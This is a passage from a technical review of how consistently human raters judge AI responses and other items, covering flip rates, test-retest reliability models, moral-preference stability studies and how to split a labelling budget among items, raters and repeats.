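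In *From Citations to Contributions* (2026), raters scored how much each section of a research article contributed, and they scored the sections of 50 articles twice. Their views of which sections were important were fairly stable, but the weights they gave those sections varied more. If a project needs only the ranking, measuring self-agreement on exact scores will make its raters seem less consistent than they are.

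An AI model that did the same task twice was more consistent than the people. Jenke and King also used a model to simulate 1,500 survey respondents, and the simulated respondents changed their answers far less often than real ones did. *From Citations to Contributions* warns that consistent answers aren't necessarily more accurate, because a model can repeat the same bias every time.

### Memory and the length of the gap

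Two studies compared different gaps between first and repeated judgments on the same task, and both found that self-agreement fell as the gap grew. *Enriching Word Alignment with Linguistic Tags* (Li, Ge and colleagues, 2010) had raters link the words of Chinese sentences to the matching words in English translations. The overlap between their original and repeated links, measured by an F-score that is 100% when the two sets are identical, was 98.15% after one week, 97.07% after two and 94.51% after a month. The rates are high because detailed rules decide most of the links, but the shortfall from 100% tripled. Kiritchenko and Mohammad's workers repeated their ratings after a few minutes to a few days, and were less consistent after longer gaps.

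The decline has two possible explanations, and the data from neither study can separate them. Raters may have remembered their earlier answers when the gap was short, which would make the short-gap figures too high. Or they may have changed their minds, or their understanding of the rules, when the gap was long. In Kiritchenko and Mohammad's study, the workers who came back after days may also have differed from those who judged the same term twice in one sitting.

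Even a modest amount of copying substantially lowers the estimated flip rate. If raters would otherwise change 32% of their answers, but recall and copy a quarter of their earlier answers, the estimate falls from 0.20 to 0.14.

*Consistency is Key* used a two-week gap between repeats, partly because of these two studies. Jenke and King waited only minutes but put other questions in between, adding more when the repeated question was easier to remember than a conjoint table. They report that in their comparison of the 11 questions, no respondent noticed a repeat. An earlier answer may still have influenced respondents who couldn't consciously recall it, or some may have noticed a repeat without mentioning it.

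Comparing rates across studies doesn't settle how long to wait before asking for a judgment again. People changed 23.0% of their answers when asked again minutes later in Jenke and King's surveys, and 25.6% after two weeks in the task on offensive language. The rates are close, but the studies differed in so many other ways that the length of the wait could have had a large effect or none.

Raters also need to work without seeing their earlier answers. In *MQM Re-Annotation* (2025), raters revised existing annotations of translation errors instead of starting from scratch. The researchers had planted false errors where no earlier rater had marked anything, and expected raters to delete or change almost all of them. Raters deleted or changed most, but kept more than expected. Revision may still improve annotations, and the researchers conclude that it does because separate groups of raters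 agreed more afterwards. But it can't measure self-agreement, because some raters will accept an answer they wouldn't have given themselves.

### Swapping the two responses

When raters compare a pair of responses, the researcher has to decide whether to show the pair in the same order the second time. Suppose 10% of raters always pick the response on the left, and the others repeat 75% of their choices. If the order stays the same, self-agreement is 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.75 = 77.5%. If the responses swap places, the raters who always pick the left choose a different response the second time, and self-agreement falls to 0.90 × 0.75 = 67.5%. The estimated flip rate is 0.13 in the first case and 0.20 in the second, even though the raters are the same.

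For a dataset in which responses were shown in random order, swapping a random half of the repeats gives a better figure than either of these, 72.5% in this example. In such data, a rater who always picks the left response adds as much noise as one who tosses a coin, and a coin-tosser changes half of their answers. Swapping half of the repeats makes the rater who always picks left change half of their answers too, on average. The difference between the swapped and unswapped halves, here 10 percentage points, also shows how many raters have the habit of picking the left response. Clayton and colleagues swapped every repeat, so their figure may slightly overstate the noise in randomly ordered data.

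Qiu and colleagues also reversed the order of the responses, but this probably mattered less in their study. Two responses are equally similar whichever comes first, so reversing them mainly made a repeated pair harder to recognize.

### The rates side by side

The table gives flip rates only where raters had two options. For AI responses, a tie on the repeat counts as a reversal. All the flip rates assume that raters flip independently and don't remember their answers.

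| Study and task | Raters | Repeated items | Selection | Gap | Self-agreement | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, preferred AI response | 10 | 75 comparisons | Pairs with large differences | 3 days | 68.0% | 0.20 |
| *Consistency is Key*, offensive language | 16 | 50 texts | High past disagreement | 2 weeks | 74.4% | 0.15 |
| Same study, anaphora | 16 | 50 texts | High past disagreement | 2 weeks | 80.5% | 0.11 |
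| Same study, sentiment (3 labels) | 16 | 50 texts | High past disagreement | 2 weeks | 69.2% | – |
| Same study, entailment (3 labels) | 16 | 50 texts | High past disagreement | 2 weeks | 72.6% | – |
| Jenke and King, two-option survey questions | 53 survey samples | One question per survey | Mostly random profiles | Minutes | 77.0% | 0.13 |
| Clayton and colleagues, choice of profile | 3,289 | One pair per person | Random profiles | Five choices | 77% | 0.13 |
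| Qiu and colleagues, similarity of AI responses (5 points) | 8 | 24 repeats per question | Pairs of varying similarity | Long delay | 67% to 79% | – |
| Kiritchenko and Mohammad, sentiment of terms (9 points) | Crowd workers | 180 terms | Half words, half phrases | Minutes to days | 63% | – |
| Li and colleagues, word alignment | Trained raters | Sets of links | Translated sentences | 1 week to 1 month | 98.2% to 94.5% (F-score) | – |

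## Is a changed answer noise, indifference or a change of mind?

The studies above measured how often people change their answers, but most didn't examine why, and the reason affects what a developer should do. More raters can outvote a careless answer. If a rater wavers because two responses are about equally good, the changed answers accurately reflect how close the responses are. If a rater has changed their mind, the earlier answer no longer represents their view.

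### Five explanations and their predictions

The simplest explanation for a changed answer is inattention, where the rater skimmed a response or clicked the wrong button. Another is that the rater is nearly indifferent between the responses, so small fluctuations decide the choice, as in random-utility models.

In 1964, the political scientist Philip Converse reported that people's answers to some political questions correlated only weakly with the answers they gave months later. He suggested that many of them had no opinion to report. Researchers call answers given without an opinion non-attitudes. According to Ghafouri and colleagues, who apply this literature to RLHF, people give them to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant, and survey results shift dramatically when "I don't know" is an option.

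The psychologist Paul Slovic argued in 1995 that people often construct a preference when someone asks for it, from whatever considerations come to mind. That would explain why a "90% survival rate" and a "10% mortality rate" lead to different choices, and why people may choose one option but score the other higher. A rater may also have changed their mind, for instance after learning that a response contained an error.

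| Explanation | Items affected | Effect of a longer gap | Other signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inattention | Easy and hard alike | None | Changed answers are often fast |
| Near-indifference | Close pairs only | None | Changed answers are often slow |
| No opinion | Topics the rater has no view on | None, since answers are already near chance | Answers don't fit the rater's views on related items |
| Constructed preference | Items with competing merits | More changes if the context differs more | Rewording or reordering shifts the answers |
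| Real change | Often several related items at once | More changes | The new answer persists |

When a rater judges one pair repeatedly, indifference and having no opinion both lead to an even split. A researcher could tell them apart by improving one of the two responses. An indifferent rater should then start to prefer it, while a rater with no opinion would keep answering at random.

### Why three occasions are needed to detect change

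Suppose 100 raters score the same response twice, a week apart, and the two sets of scores correlate at 0.60. Reliability is the share of the variance in one week's scores that comes from real differences in the raters' opinions that week. Stability is the correlation between their real opinions in the two weeks. If reliability is the same in both weeks and the errors are unrelated, the correlation between the scores is reliability times stability. A correlation of 0.60 could come from fixed opinions measured with a reliability of 0.60, from perfectly measured opinions with a stability of 0.60, or from many combinations in between.

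The sociologist David Heise solved this problem in 1969 by adding a third occasion. Valera, in *Two Path Analytic Models of Test-Retest Reliability*, sets out the method. Let ρ be the reliability, r₁₂ the correlation between the scores on occasions 1 and 2, and s₁₂ the stability between them. Then

r₁₂ = ρ s₁₂

r₂₃ = ρ s₂₃

r₁₃ = ρ s₁₂ s₂₃.

Multiplying the first two equations and dividing by the third leaves

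ρ = r₁₂ r₂₃ / r₁₃.

If the correlations are 0.60 between neighbouring weeks and 0.50 between the first and third, reliability is 0.36/0.50 = 0.72. Stability is 0.60/0.72 = 0.83 from one week to the next and 0.50/0.72 = 0.69 over the whole period. The method works because noise lowers every correlation equally, however long the gap, while lasting changes accumulate. If the correlation between the first and third weeks had also been 0.60, reliability would have been 0.60 and opinions perfectly stable. If it had been 0.36, the scores would have been perfectly reliable and all the inconsistency would have been real change.

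Valera applied the method to a knowledge test that 74 adults took before a course on family planning, immediately afterwards and six months later. Scores before and after the course correlated at only 0.59. The test was accurate, with an estimated reliability of 0.98, but the stability was 0.60 because the course had changed how much the adults knew relative to one another. Without the third set of scores, the low correlation would have suggested a poor test.

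The first of the method's three main assumptions is that reliability is the same on every occasion. An alternative by Wiley and Wiley (1970) assumes equal error variance instead, so reliability can rise as opinions spread out and fall as they converge.

The second assumption is that errors on different occasions are unrelated, and memory can violate it. Suppose opinions never change and reliability is 0.60, but raters remember some of their answers from the week before. If this raises the correlations between neighbouring weeks to 0.70 and leaves the correlation between the first and third weeks at 0.60, the formula gives a reliability of 0.82 and a stability of 0.73 over the whole period, so opinions appear to have changed when they have not. *Estimating Reliability in Cross-National Longitudinal Survey Measures* describes three-wave models as needing no assumption about memory. That is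 reasonable when the waves are years apart, but not for raters who return after three days.

The third assumption is that a person's opinion at the first interview affects their opinion at the third only through their opinion at the second. Temporary changes violate this. Hout and Hastings (2016), in *Reliability of the Core Items in the General Social Survey*, found low estimated reliability for questions about unemployment and hours worked, which they attribute to the recession's effects on people's lives. Someone who loses a job before the second interview and finds one before the third looks like someone who gave a wrong answer at the second.

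*Stability of three-wave simplex estimates of reliability* warns that even minor violations of this third assumption can cause large bias, and that the estimates can be very imprecise. In the example with 100 raters, the reliability of 0.72 would have a standard error of about 0.11 if scores are normally distributed. In one of Valera's examples, an attitude scale given to 30 students, an estimated stability was above 1, which is impossible for a correlation.

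The formula also works for choices if 1 − 2r replaces the correlation and (1 − 2f)² replaces the reliability, where r is the share of answers that change between two occasions and f is the flip rate. This assumes that raters are as likely to switch their real preference from X to Y as from Y to X. If 26% of answers change between neighbouring sessions and 32% between the first and third, then (1 − 2f)² is 0.48 × 0.48/0.36 = 0.64, so f is 0.10. The chance that a rater's real preference changes from one session to the next is 12.5%.

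### What repeats within a session add

In Birnbaum's design, described earlier, raters answer each question twice in a session. Comparing the 18% of answers that change within a session with the 26% that change between sessions gives the same 12.5% without a third session.

Repeating items within each of three sessions can also distinguish temporary states from lasting changes. If the 12.5% are lasting changes, they accumulate, and 32% of answers differ between the first and third sessions. If raters instead form a new preference at the start of each session and keep it until the session ends, the difference between the first and third sessions stays at 26%. With only one judgment per session, Heise's method would count these new preferences as noise.

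Repeating a question within a session raises the risk that raters remember their answers. If memory lowers the rate of changed answers within sessions from 18% to 10%, the estimated chance of a change of mind rises from 12.5% to 20%.

### Choosing who gets a kidney

Two studies repeated items often enough to test several of these explanations. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024), online participants chose which of two hypothetical patients should get the only available kidney. The patients differed in features such as the years of life they would gain and how long they had waited. Participants made 60 comparisons per session, in up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six comparisons, three meant to be easy and three controversial, appeared in every session, with the patients' positions and the order of the features varied. The analysis covers 19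 people in Study One and 52 in Study Two, where the six comparisons appeared twice per session.

Boerstler and colleagues counted how often people departed from their own most common choice, which is closer to a flip rate than to the self-disagreement rate. Their abstract gives a rate of around 10% to 18% for controversial cases, but the averages they report for the four cases that really divided people run from 10.3% to 14.2%. Given how much individuals varied, the 14.2% average means that two answers from the same person would differ about 21% of the time, slightly below the 23% in Jenke and King's surveys.

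Inattention explains little of this. The researchers excluded sessions in which a participant failed an attention check. On the easy cases, people departed from their usual choice about 1% of the time or less. Someone answering at random would depart from it half the time, so at most about 2% of these answers were random. Careless reading could still have mattered more on the hard cases, since a glance at one or two features is often enough to get an easy case right.

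Response times suggest the same conclusion. Unusual answers to the three controversial cases in Study Two took 11.4 to 13.7 seconds on average, compared with 9.1 to 10.0 seconds for usual ones. In Jenke and King's surveys, by contrast, people who answered in about two seconds were the least consistent. Participants in Study Two also had to confirm each choice, and they went back in fewer than 2% of trials on any repeated case, so misclicks account for few of the changes.

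Near-indifference fits better. Boerstler and colleagues used each person's choices to estimate how much weight they gave each feature, then used those weights to calculate how far apart the two patients were for that person. On controversial cases, people were more consistent when the gap was larger, with a correlation of 0.43. The estimate is partly circular, because the choices used to calculate the weights included the repeated cases.

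The extended version of *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* shows how many people were consistent to what degree. Adding up the three controversial cases in Study Two gives 165 combinations of person and case:

| Share of answers matching the person's usual choice | Combinations |
|---|---|
| 100% | 58 (35%) |
| 80% to 99% | 66 (40%) |
| 70% to 79% | 16 (10%) |
| 50% to 69% | 25 (15%) |

If everyone either had a fixed view or answered at random, few combinations would fall between 80% and 99%. Each combination had roughly ten to twenty answers. A person tossing a coin would score between 80% and 99% about 11% of the time with ten answers and 1% of the time with twenty. The 40% of combinations in that row must therefore come mostly from people who leaned one way but sometimes chose the other. Random answers can't account for much more than the bottom row, which probably also includes people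 who found the two patients equally deserving.

### Do preferences change over two weeks?

Boerstler and colleagues also fitted a separate statistical model to each participant's answers in each session. Two models of the same person made the same prediction for about 80% of all possible comparisons, compared with about 88% for simulated participants who followed fixed rules perfectly. The researchers take the difference as evidence that people changed how they decided. But someone with fixed priorities who answers 10% of comparisons at random would also produce models with different predictions. To rule this out, the simulation would have needed to include such participants.

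*Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025), a larger study by some of the same researchers, tested whether agreement falls as time passes. It analysed 404 people who had completed three to five sessions, about two days apart on average. Each session again had 60 kidney comparisons, now with eight features per patient. Six of these comparisons appeared twice in every session. People departed from their usual choice 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the comparison, and more often when the patients' advantages were more evenly balanced.

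Carelessness could play a larger part here. If the 6% for the clearest comparisons came from random answers, about 12% of all answers would be random. That is an upper limit, since some people may have found those comparisons hard. Keswani and colleagues estimated each person's weights only from comparisons that weren't repeated, which avoids the circularity in the earlier study. They again found less consistency on comparisons that were close according to that person's weights. However, they didn't rescale the weights, and random answering shrinks weights of this kind, so a careless person would seem to find every comparison close.

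The more time passed between a person's sessions, the less the models fitted to those sessions agreed (rank correlation −0.12). Noise that stayed constant over time would not produce this pattern, so it is the best evidence in either study that some preferences changed. The effect is small, and it could arise partly because less careful participants waited longer between sessions. Their models would then agree less at long gaps even if nobody's priorities had changed.

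Keswani and colleagues then divided participants into four groups by how consistent their answers and their fitted models were. In the 153 people who were below the median on both measures, estimated priorities seemed to shift strongly over time, with a correlation of 0.74 between session number and total shift. This correlation is weak evidence of change because total shift adds up the squared differences between successive sessions, so it can only increase, even if the estimates fluctuate around fixed priorities. A better sign of change in this group is that, in three of four tests, models trained on one session made more errors as the number of later comparisons grew.

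The 147 most consistent people also changed in one respect, relying increasingly on the feature that mattered most to them. Keswani and colleagues suggest that participants may have become tired and taken a shortcut, in which case their early choices are the better guide. Or participants may have worked out what they cared about, in which case their later choices are. Choices alone can't show which happened, so the researchers recommend asking people for their reasons.

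Their data could show more about noise and changes of mind than they have reported. Each repeated comparison appeared twice in a session that took about 22 minutes, but the 6% to 20% figure combines repeats within and between sessions. Separate rates for the two kinds of repeat would allow the calculation in Birnbaum's design, and comparing answers given one, two and three sessions apart would show whether the changes lasted.

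People sometimes reverse moral judgments that weren't close calls. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022), in *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, asked 288 people whether someone should sacrifice one person to save five, on a scale from 1 (definitely) to 7 (definitely not), and asked again about a week later. In two of the dilemmas, 16% and 20% of people crossed the midpoint. They moved by 3.4 points on average, although going from 3 to 5 would have been enough, so many of them had expressed a fairly clear view at least once. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong point out that such changes are welcome if people have thought of a good reason, and a problem only if they are arbitrary.

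### Greetings and harmful requests

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that many ratings used in RLHF are non-attitudes or constructed preferences. In the PRISM dataset, they found 44 cases where a rater gave the same exchange with the same model scores at least 15 points apart. They sorted these cases, which include the greeting described earlier, by likely cause.

| Category | Cases | Example | Scores |
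|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | 25 | A polite reply to a greeting | 10, 50, 100 |
| Constructed preference | 14 | A neutral answer about whether a celebrity is a good role model | 87, 54 |
| Measurement artifact | 4 | A reply that only repeats the user's words | 47, 1 |
| Genuine but unsettled view | 1 | Agreement with a political statement | 63, 85 |

These numbers can't show how common non-attitudes are. The researchers picked the cases because the scores differed, so raters who gave a greeting the same score every time are not among the 44. A wider search found that 136 of 683 pairs with similar prompts (20%) were inconsistent. But in 71 of the 136, the responses were not the same, so a rater may have had good reason to score them differently.

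The categories also depend on how Ghafouri and colleagues read the content. They classified a case as a non-attitude when they could think of no plausible reason to rate the exchange higher or lower. All 18 cases involving greetings, thanks and similar exchanges fell into that category. This pattern largely follows from the definition, though the researchers see it as support for their scheme. Inattention would explain these cases equally well, since careless raters make mistakes on easy items too. The researchers reply that inconsistency persists among people who pass attention checks, which makes carelessness less likely as a general explanation but doesn't rule it out for a particular greeting.

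They looked for evidence of constructed preferences in PluriHarms, where 100 people rated how harmful it would be for an AI system to answer various requests. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's controls and 0 to another request that the researchers considered equivalent. Across three such pairs, 16.7% of ratings differed by more than 30 points.

Nobody rated exactly the same request twice, so this 16.7% mixes the effect of wording with ordinary inconsistency. The averages help separate them. For the reactor requests, the average rating was 79.6 with one wording and 64.7 with the other. Random errors would rarely shift the average that far, so either the wording mattered or raters saw a real difference between the requests. For two requests about finding security flaws in software, 22.2% of people gave ratings more than 30 points apart, but the averages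 were almost equal (48.2 and 49.3). That looks more like noise, or like wording that affected people in opposite ways.

### Are inconsistent raters more lenient?

Ghafouri and colleagues also report that inconsistency biases the results. In PluriHarms, the less consistent half of raters gave harm scores 13 points lower on average than the more consistent half. In the paper's main result, filtering out the inconsistent raters reversed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of requests.

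Their measure of inconsistency uses a rater's scores for different requests on one theme, such as self-harm or privacy, rather than repeated scores for the same request. It compares the variance of these scores with that of random sets of the rater's scores. A rater who carefully distinguishes mild from serious requests about self-harm will therefore seem less consistent than one who gives them all the same score.

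The scale's upper limit may create part of the link with leniency. Suppose a lenient rater scores five requests on a serious theme at 50, 60, 70, 80 and 90. A stricter rater sees the same differences but would score each request 30 points higher. Since the scale stops at 100, the stricter rater's scores are 80, 90, 100, 100 and 100, and the variance falls from 250 to 80. Comparing each rater with their own random sets removes some of this effect, because the strict rater's scores are compressed in those sets too. It doesn't remove the effect for themes where nearly every request is serious. On mild themes the bias can be in the opposite direction, so the overall effect depends on the mix of requests.

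The 18.6% appears to be two counts added together. In an appendix, the researchers describe drawing repeated samples of five raters. Compared with samples from all raters, the majority verdict changed for 17 of the 150 requests in PluriHarms when they sampled only consistent raters, and for 11 when they sampled only inconsistent ones. Only the first count reflects removing the inconsistent raters, which would have changed about 11% of verdicts. Some verdicts would change even if the researchers removed half of the raters at random, particularly for requests with average scores near the cutoff of 50. Without a comparison with random removal, it is unclear how much of the 11% is due to consistency, or whether filtering would make the verdicts better.

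### Is choosing A 75% of the time a preference?

A defender of random-utility models could explain all of these findings as weak preferences. If a rater picks A over B three times out of four, they slightly prefer A, and a reward model can represent that with a small gap between the two scores. Ghafouri and colleagues agree that this is often the right interpretation, but they object that the models don't distinguish weak preferences from having no preference at all, or from answers that depend on things a reward model shouldn't learn, such as wording or position.

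Enough repeats can rule out random answering. A person tossing a coin would split four answers three to one half of the time, so a 75% share of four answers is very weak evidence of a preference. With twenty answers, a coin-tosser would give the same answer at least fifteen times only about 4% of the time. The kidney data have enough answers per person to show that many unstable raters lean one way.

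More repeats with the same presentation can't separate a rater's preference from the effects of position or wording. A rater with no view who picks the left response 75% of the time will seem to prefer A whenever A is on the left. Swapping the responses on some repeats, as described earlier, reveals this habit, and rewording the prompt on others similarly tests for the effect of wording.

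## How should a labelling budget be divided among items, raters and repeats?

Repeated answers from one rater show more precisely what that rater prefers, but the same money could pay for more raters or more items. Generalizability theory handles this choice with a planning step called a decision study, which Stanford AIMS Lab credits to Cronbach and colleagues' 1972 book. A developer estimates the variance components in a pilot, then calculates how reliable the results would be with different numbers of items, raters and repeats.

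### A new rater or another repeat

Suppose a developer can afford six judgments of each response and wants to rank the responses by average opinion. The pilot gave the same components as the earlier example: 0.30 for items, 0.10 for severity, 0.25 for the rater-by-item interaction and 0.35 for the residual. If the same raters judge every response, only the interaction and the residual add error to the ranking.

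| Six judgments of each response | Error variance | Generalizability coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| Six raters, once each | 0.25/6 + 0.35/6 = 0.100 | 0.75 |
| Three raters, twice each | 0.25/3 + 0.35/6 = 0.142 | 0.68 |
| One rater, six times | 0.25/1 + 0.35/6 = 0.308 | 0.49 |

The residual contributes the same amount in every row, and only the interaction changes. At equal cost, adding a rater therefore reduces error more than repeating a judgment whenever raters have any stable tastes. Six judgments from one rater leave slightly more error than one judgment from each of two raters, which would have an error variance of 0.30. If each response had its own raters, differences in severity would also add to the error, and the three coefficients would fall to 0.72, 0.63 and 0.42.

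The same formula gives the number of raters needed to reach a target coefficient. Reaching 0.90 takes 18 raters judging once each, or 13 raters judging twice each, for a total of 26 judgments. The first number depends on the interaction and the residual only through their sum, 0.60, so a developer can calculate it from a pilot without repeats.

Repeats might still be worthwhile if they cost much less than judgments from new raters, for example because every new rater needs training or a specialist's fee. With these components, a second judgment from the same rater is the better purchase only if a new rater's judgment costs more than about 2.4 times as much.

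The advice reverses if the developer wants one person's ranking of the responses. That person's tastes are then part of the signal, which has a variance of 0.30 + 0.25 = 0.55. One judgment per response has a reliability of 0.55/(0.55 + 0.35) = 0.61, and averaging two raises it to 0.55/(0.55 + 0.175) = 0.76.

Judgments from other raters can't replace that second judgment. Even a perfect measurement of average opinion would explain only 0.30/0.55, or 55%, of the variance in how this person sees the responses, which is less than the 61% explained by a single judgment from the person.

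### When new items cost money

These examples fixed the number of items. A developer who wants a system's average score over all the prompts users might send also has to decide how many to test. The choice of prompts adds error too, because a different sample would give a different average. Stanford AIMS Lab points out that items and raters can substitute for each other only up to a point, so the larger source of error should get more of the money.

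Let a be the variance between items, and b the variance of single judgments of one item by different raters. With N items and K raters per item, the variance of the overall average is

(a + b/K) / N.

Preparing an item costs c₀ and each judgment costs c, so a budget of B pays for N = B/(c₀ + cK) items. Substituting this for N gives

(a + b/K)(c₀ + cK) / B = (ac₀ + bc + acK + bc₀/K) / B.

Only the terms acK and bc₀/K depend on the number of raters. More raters per item increase acK, because fewer items fit into the budget, and reduce bc₀/K, because each item's average is more precise. The product of these two terms is constant, so their sum is smallest when they are equal. Setting acK = bc₀/K gives

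K = √(bc₀ / (ac)).

In the worked example, a is 0.30 and b is 0.10 + 0.25 + 0.35 = 0.70. For prices, *Balancing the Budget* (2025) cites earlier work that paid $0.67 per human preference judgment and estimated $0.50 to $1.00 for a human-written training example. If a new item costs $1.00 and a judgment $0.67, the best K is √(0.70 × 1.00 / (0.30 × 0.67)) = 1.9, or about two raters per item. With $1,000 to spend, the options are:

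| Raters per item | Items | Standard error of the average score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 599 | 0.041 |
| 2 | 427 | 0.039 |
| 3 | 332 | 0.040 |
| 6 | 199 | 0.046 |

One, two and three raters per item give almost the same precision, so a rough estimate of the components is good enough. The price of an item matters more. If an expert charged $20 to write each item, about eight raters per item would be best. If a language model wrote them for a fraction of a cent each, the formula would give a K far below one, so it would be best to use one rater per item and as many items as possible.

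The formula assumes that different items have different raters. If a fixed panel of ten people did all the judging, their average severity would add 0.10/10 = 0.01 to the variance, however many items they judged. With two of the ten judging each item, the standard error would be about 0.11 instead of 0.04. For an average score, having a large pool of raters therefore matters more than choosing the best K. The panel's severity cancels out, however, when the same panel scores two systems and the developer only wants the difference between them.

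Comparing two systems on the same prompts also changes a, which becomes the variance across prompts in the first system's lead over the second. If one system is better by a similar amount on every prompt, this variance is small and it helps to use more raters per item. If a is 0.05 and everything else stays the same, the best K rises from about two to about five.

### How many raters does a test set need?

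Two simulation studies by largely the same researchers, from the Rochester Institute of Technology and Google, recommend many more raters than that. In *Forest vs Tree*, Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2026) looked for the smallest test set that could show that one AI model matches human judgments better than another. They based their simulations on five sets of human labels: toxicity ratings of social media comments, safety ratings of chatbot conversations (DICES), offensiveness ratings that people in 21 countries gave to texts (D3code), and two sets of answers to questions about job-related tweets.

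For each simulated item, the raters and model A give each answer with the same probabilities, so model A is ideal. Model B's probabilities are these mixed with random noise. Pandita and colleagues varied the budget from 100 to 50,000 human judgments and the number of raters per item from 1 to 500, and checked which combinations gave a statistically significant difference between the models.

On every dataset, at least one way of scoring the models needed no more than 1,000 judgments, and the smallest budgets almost always used more than ten raters per item. Korn and Welty (2026), two of the researchers, conclude in *Building better AI benchmarks* that the usual one to five raters per item are often too few.

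The best number of raters per item depended heavily on the metric. Accuracy compares a model's most common answer with the raters' most common answer. Total variation compares the full distributions, so a model scores well if it answers "toxic" about as often as raters do. The table shows the smallest budget that gave a significant result when noise made up 30% of model B's mixture, and the best number of raters per item at that budget. The number of items is the budget divided by the number of raters per item.

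| Dataset | Accuracy: judgments | Raters per item | Items | Total variation: judgments | Raters per item | Items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 2,500 | 1 | 2,500 | 1,000 | 120 | 8 |
| DICES | 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 | 500 | 80 | 6 |
| D3code | 2,500 | 2 | 1,250 | 1,000 | 140 | 7 |
| Jobs, question 1 | 250 | 1 | 250 | 250 | 40 | 6 |
| Jobs, question 3 | 500 | 100 | 5 | 250 | 240 | 1 |

When models are compared by accuracy, adding raters can make the difference between them harder to detect. In the simulation, each model answers every item as many times as there are raters. With enough answers, even the noisy model's most common answer is usually right, so its accuracy approaches the ideal model's. In one set of simulations with 2,500 judgments, model A had the higher accuracy 86% of the time with one rater per item, but only 41% with 100 raters on each of 25 items.

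For total variation, the best designs have too few items to copy directly, because six or eight comments can't represent everything that people post online. Six or eight items are enough in the simulation because model B is further than model A from the raters' answers on every item, which corresponds to a small value of a in the cost formula. Real models tend to be better on some items and worse on others, so finding out which model is better overall takes many more items.

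The best number of raters per item also depends on the statistic. For total variation, the significance test worked best with 40 to 240 raters per item, but the confidence intervals were narrowest with one to eight. The measured difference between the models grew with the number of raters, which helped the significance test even though the intervals widened. Pandita and colleagues acknowledge that they tried only one kind of noise and did not check their recommendations on newly collected data.

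The companion study, *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (Homan, Korn and colleagues, 2026), deals with numerical ratings. It extends a simulator from *Follow the leader(board) with confidence* (Wein, Homan and colleagues, 2023). The simulator had always used 1,000 items with five responses each. Homan and colleagues fitted it to real datasets, including the toxicity comments and 3,057 tweets that had each been judged for offensiveness by five raters. They found that even five to ten responses per item are often too few for a reliable significance test. When they measured each model's average distance from the mean human rating, a test set of 1,000 items needed at least 25 raters per item, or 25,000 judgments. At a fixed budget, using as many as 100 raters per item could improve the test.

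Their results also depend on the metric. If the metric counts the items on which one model comes closer to the raters than the other does, adding items helps more than adding raters. Small errors in an item's average rating seldom change which model is closer, so making that average more precise helps less.

The necessary budget depends on how different the models are and how the test measures the difference, so the 25,000 judgments here are consistent with the 1,000 in *Forest vs Tree*. Because a mixture with 30% noise is a fairly large defect, a developer comparing two versions of a good model would probably need many more than 1,000 judgments.

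Both studies vary the number of raters per item, but neither has a rater judge the same item twice. Homan and colleagues treat the responses to an item as an anonymous sample, which they say is valid if, for example, each rater judges at most one item. The 25 ratings therefore have to come from 25 people. Five people judging five times each would give much less information about average opinion, as the decision study showed.

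### Relabelling old items or labelling new ones

Training data only has to produce a good model, not measure something precisely as a test set does. A model can average out errors across similar items, so it may not need a reliable label for each one. Since the 2000s, machine learning researchers have debated whether to buy first labels for new items or extra labels, normally from other raters, for items that already have one.

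*Get Another Label?* (Sheng, Provost and Ipeirotis, 2008) starts from the accuracy of a majority vote. If each label is right with probability 0.7, the majority of three is right with probability 0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.78. At 0.9 per label, the majority of three is right 97% of the time, and further labels add little accuracy.

They then trained classifiers on 12 datasets, adding random errors to the labels. When labels cost money but items were free, either relabelling old examples or labelling new ones could work better. On a dataset of edible and poisonous mushrooms, relabelling 100 examples was better than labelling new ones when only 60% of labels were right. With 50 examples and 80% of labels right, labelling new examples was better, since the existing labels were already fairly good and the classifier could still learn a lot from more examples.

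Repeated labelling compared more favourably when items also cost money. When an item cost three times as much as a label and 60% of labels were right, buying five labels per item beat buying one on 11 of the 12 datasets and tied on the other. Choosing which items to relabel helped further. Sheng and colleagues got an average accuracy of 73.7% by relabelling all items in turn, and 79.5% by concentrating on items where both the existing labels and the classifier's predictions were uncertain.

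*Learning From Noisy Singly-labeled Data* (Khetan, Lipton and Anandkumar, 2017) argues for one label per item when items are free. Earlier methods needed several labels per item to identify unreliable workers. This method trains a model on the single labels, estimates each worker's error rates by comparing their labels with the model's predictions, and then retrains the model with less weight on unreliable labels. It works only if each worker labels many items.

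In their theory, single labels are better when workers are right at least 82.5% of the time, assuming two categories and equally good workers. If the more popular response counts as right, the contractors who judged OpenAI's comparisons in 2022 would be just above this threshold, at about 84%. The threshold comes from comparing upper limits on the error, so the real one could be lower. In a simulation where only a fifth of the workers were reliable and the rest answered at random, single labels still gave the best image classifier. Single labels also did best on real annotations of everyday photographs. But with an older method of estimating worker quality, going from one label per item to five improved the results.

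Much of the disagreement between the two papers comes from their different cost assumptions and training methods. Khetan and colleagues assumed that items were free and used a method that could identify bad workers from one label per item. Sheng and colleagues did not estimate how good each worker was, and found that relabelling helped most when items were expensive and labels were poor.

Both papers also assume that every item has one right label, which may not be true of preferences. Sheng and colleagues tested an alternative to the majority vote that keeps every distinct label and weights it. It usually did better than the majority vote when 60% of labels were right, but no better when 80% were. For a Bradley-Terry reward model, the simplest equivalent is to train on all the votes.

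### Recent evidence on preference data

One label per pair is still the norm for reward models. To imitate typical data collection, *ResponseRank* (2025) used one randomly chosen label from the four available for each pair in the MultiPref dataset. The cost formula also favors single labels because language models can write new responses almost for free.

Training can work with many noisy labels if the dataset is large. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) describes an experiment with 300,000 simulated comparisons, each labelled once, in which 33.6% of the labels differed from what a noise-free judge would have said. Performance followed the same scaling trend as with perfect labels, though a little less closely. The paper's theory predicts this trend for noisy labels only when there are more comparisons than perfect labels would require. The experiment did not test whether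 collecting several labels on fewer pairs would have worked better.

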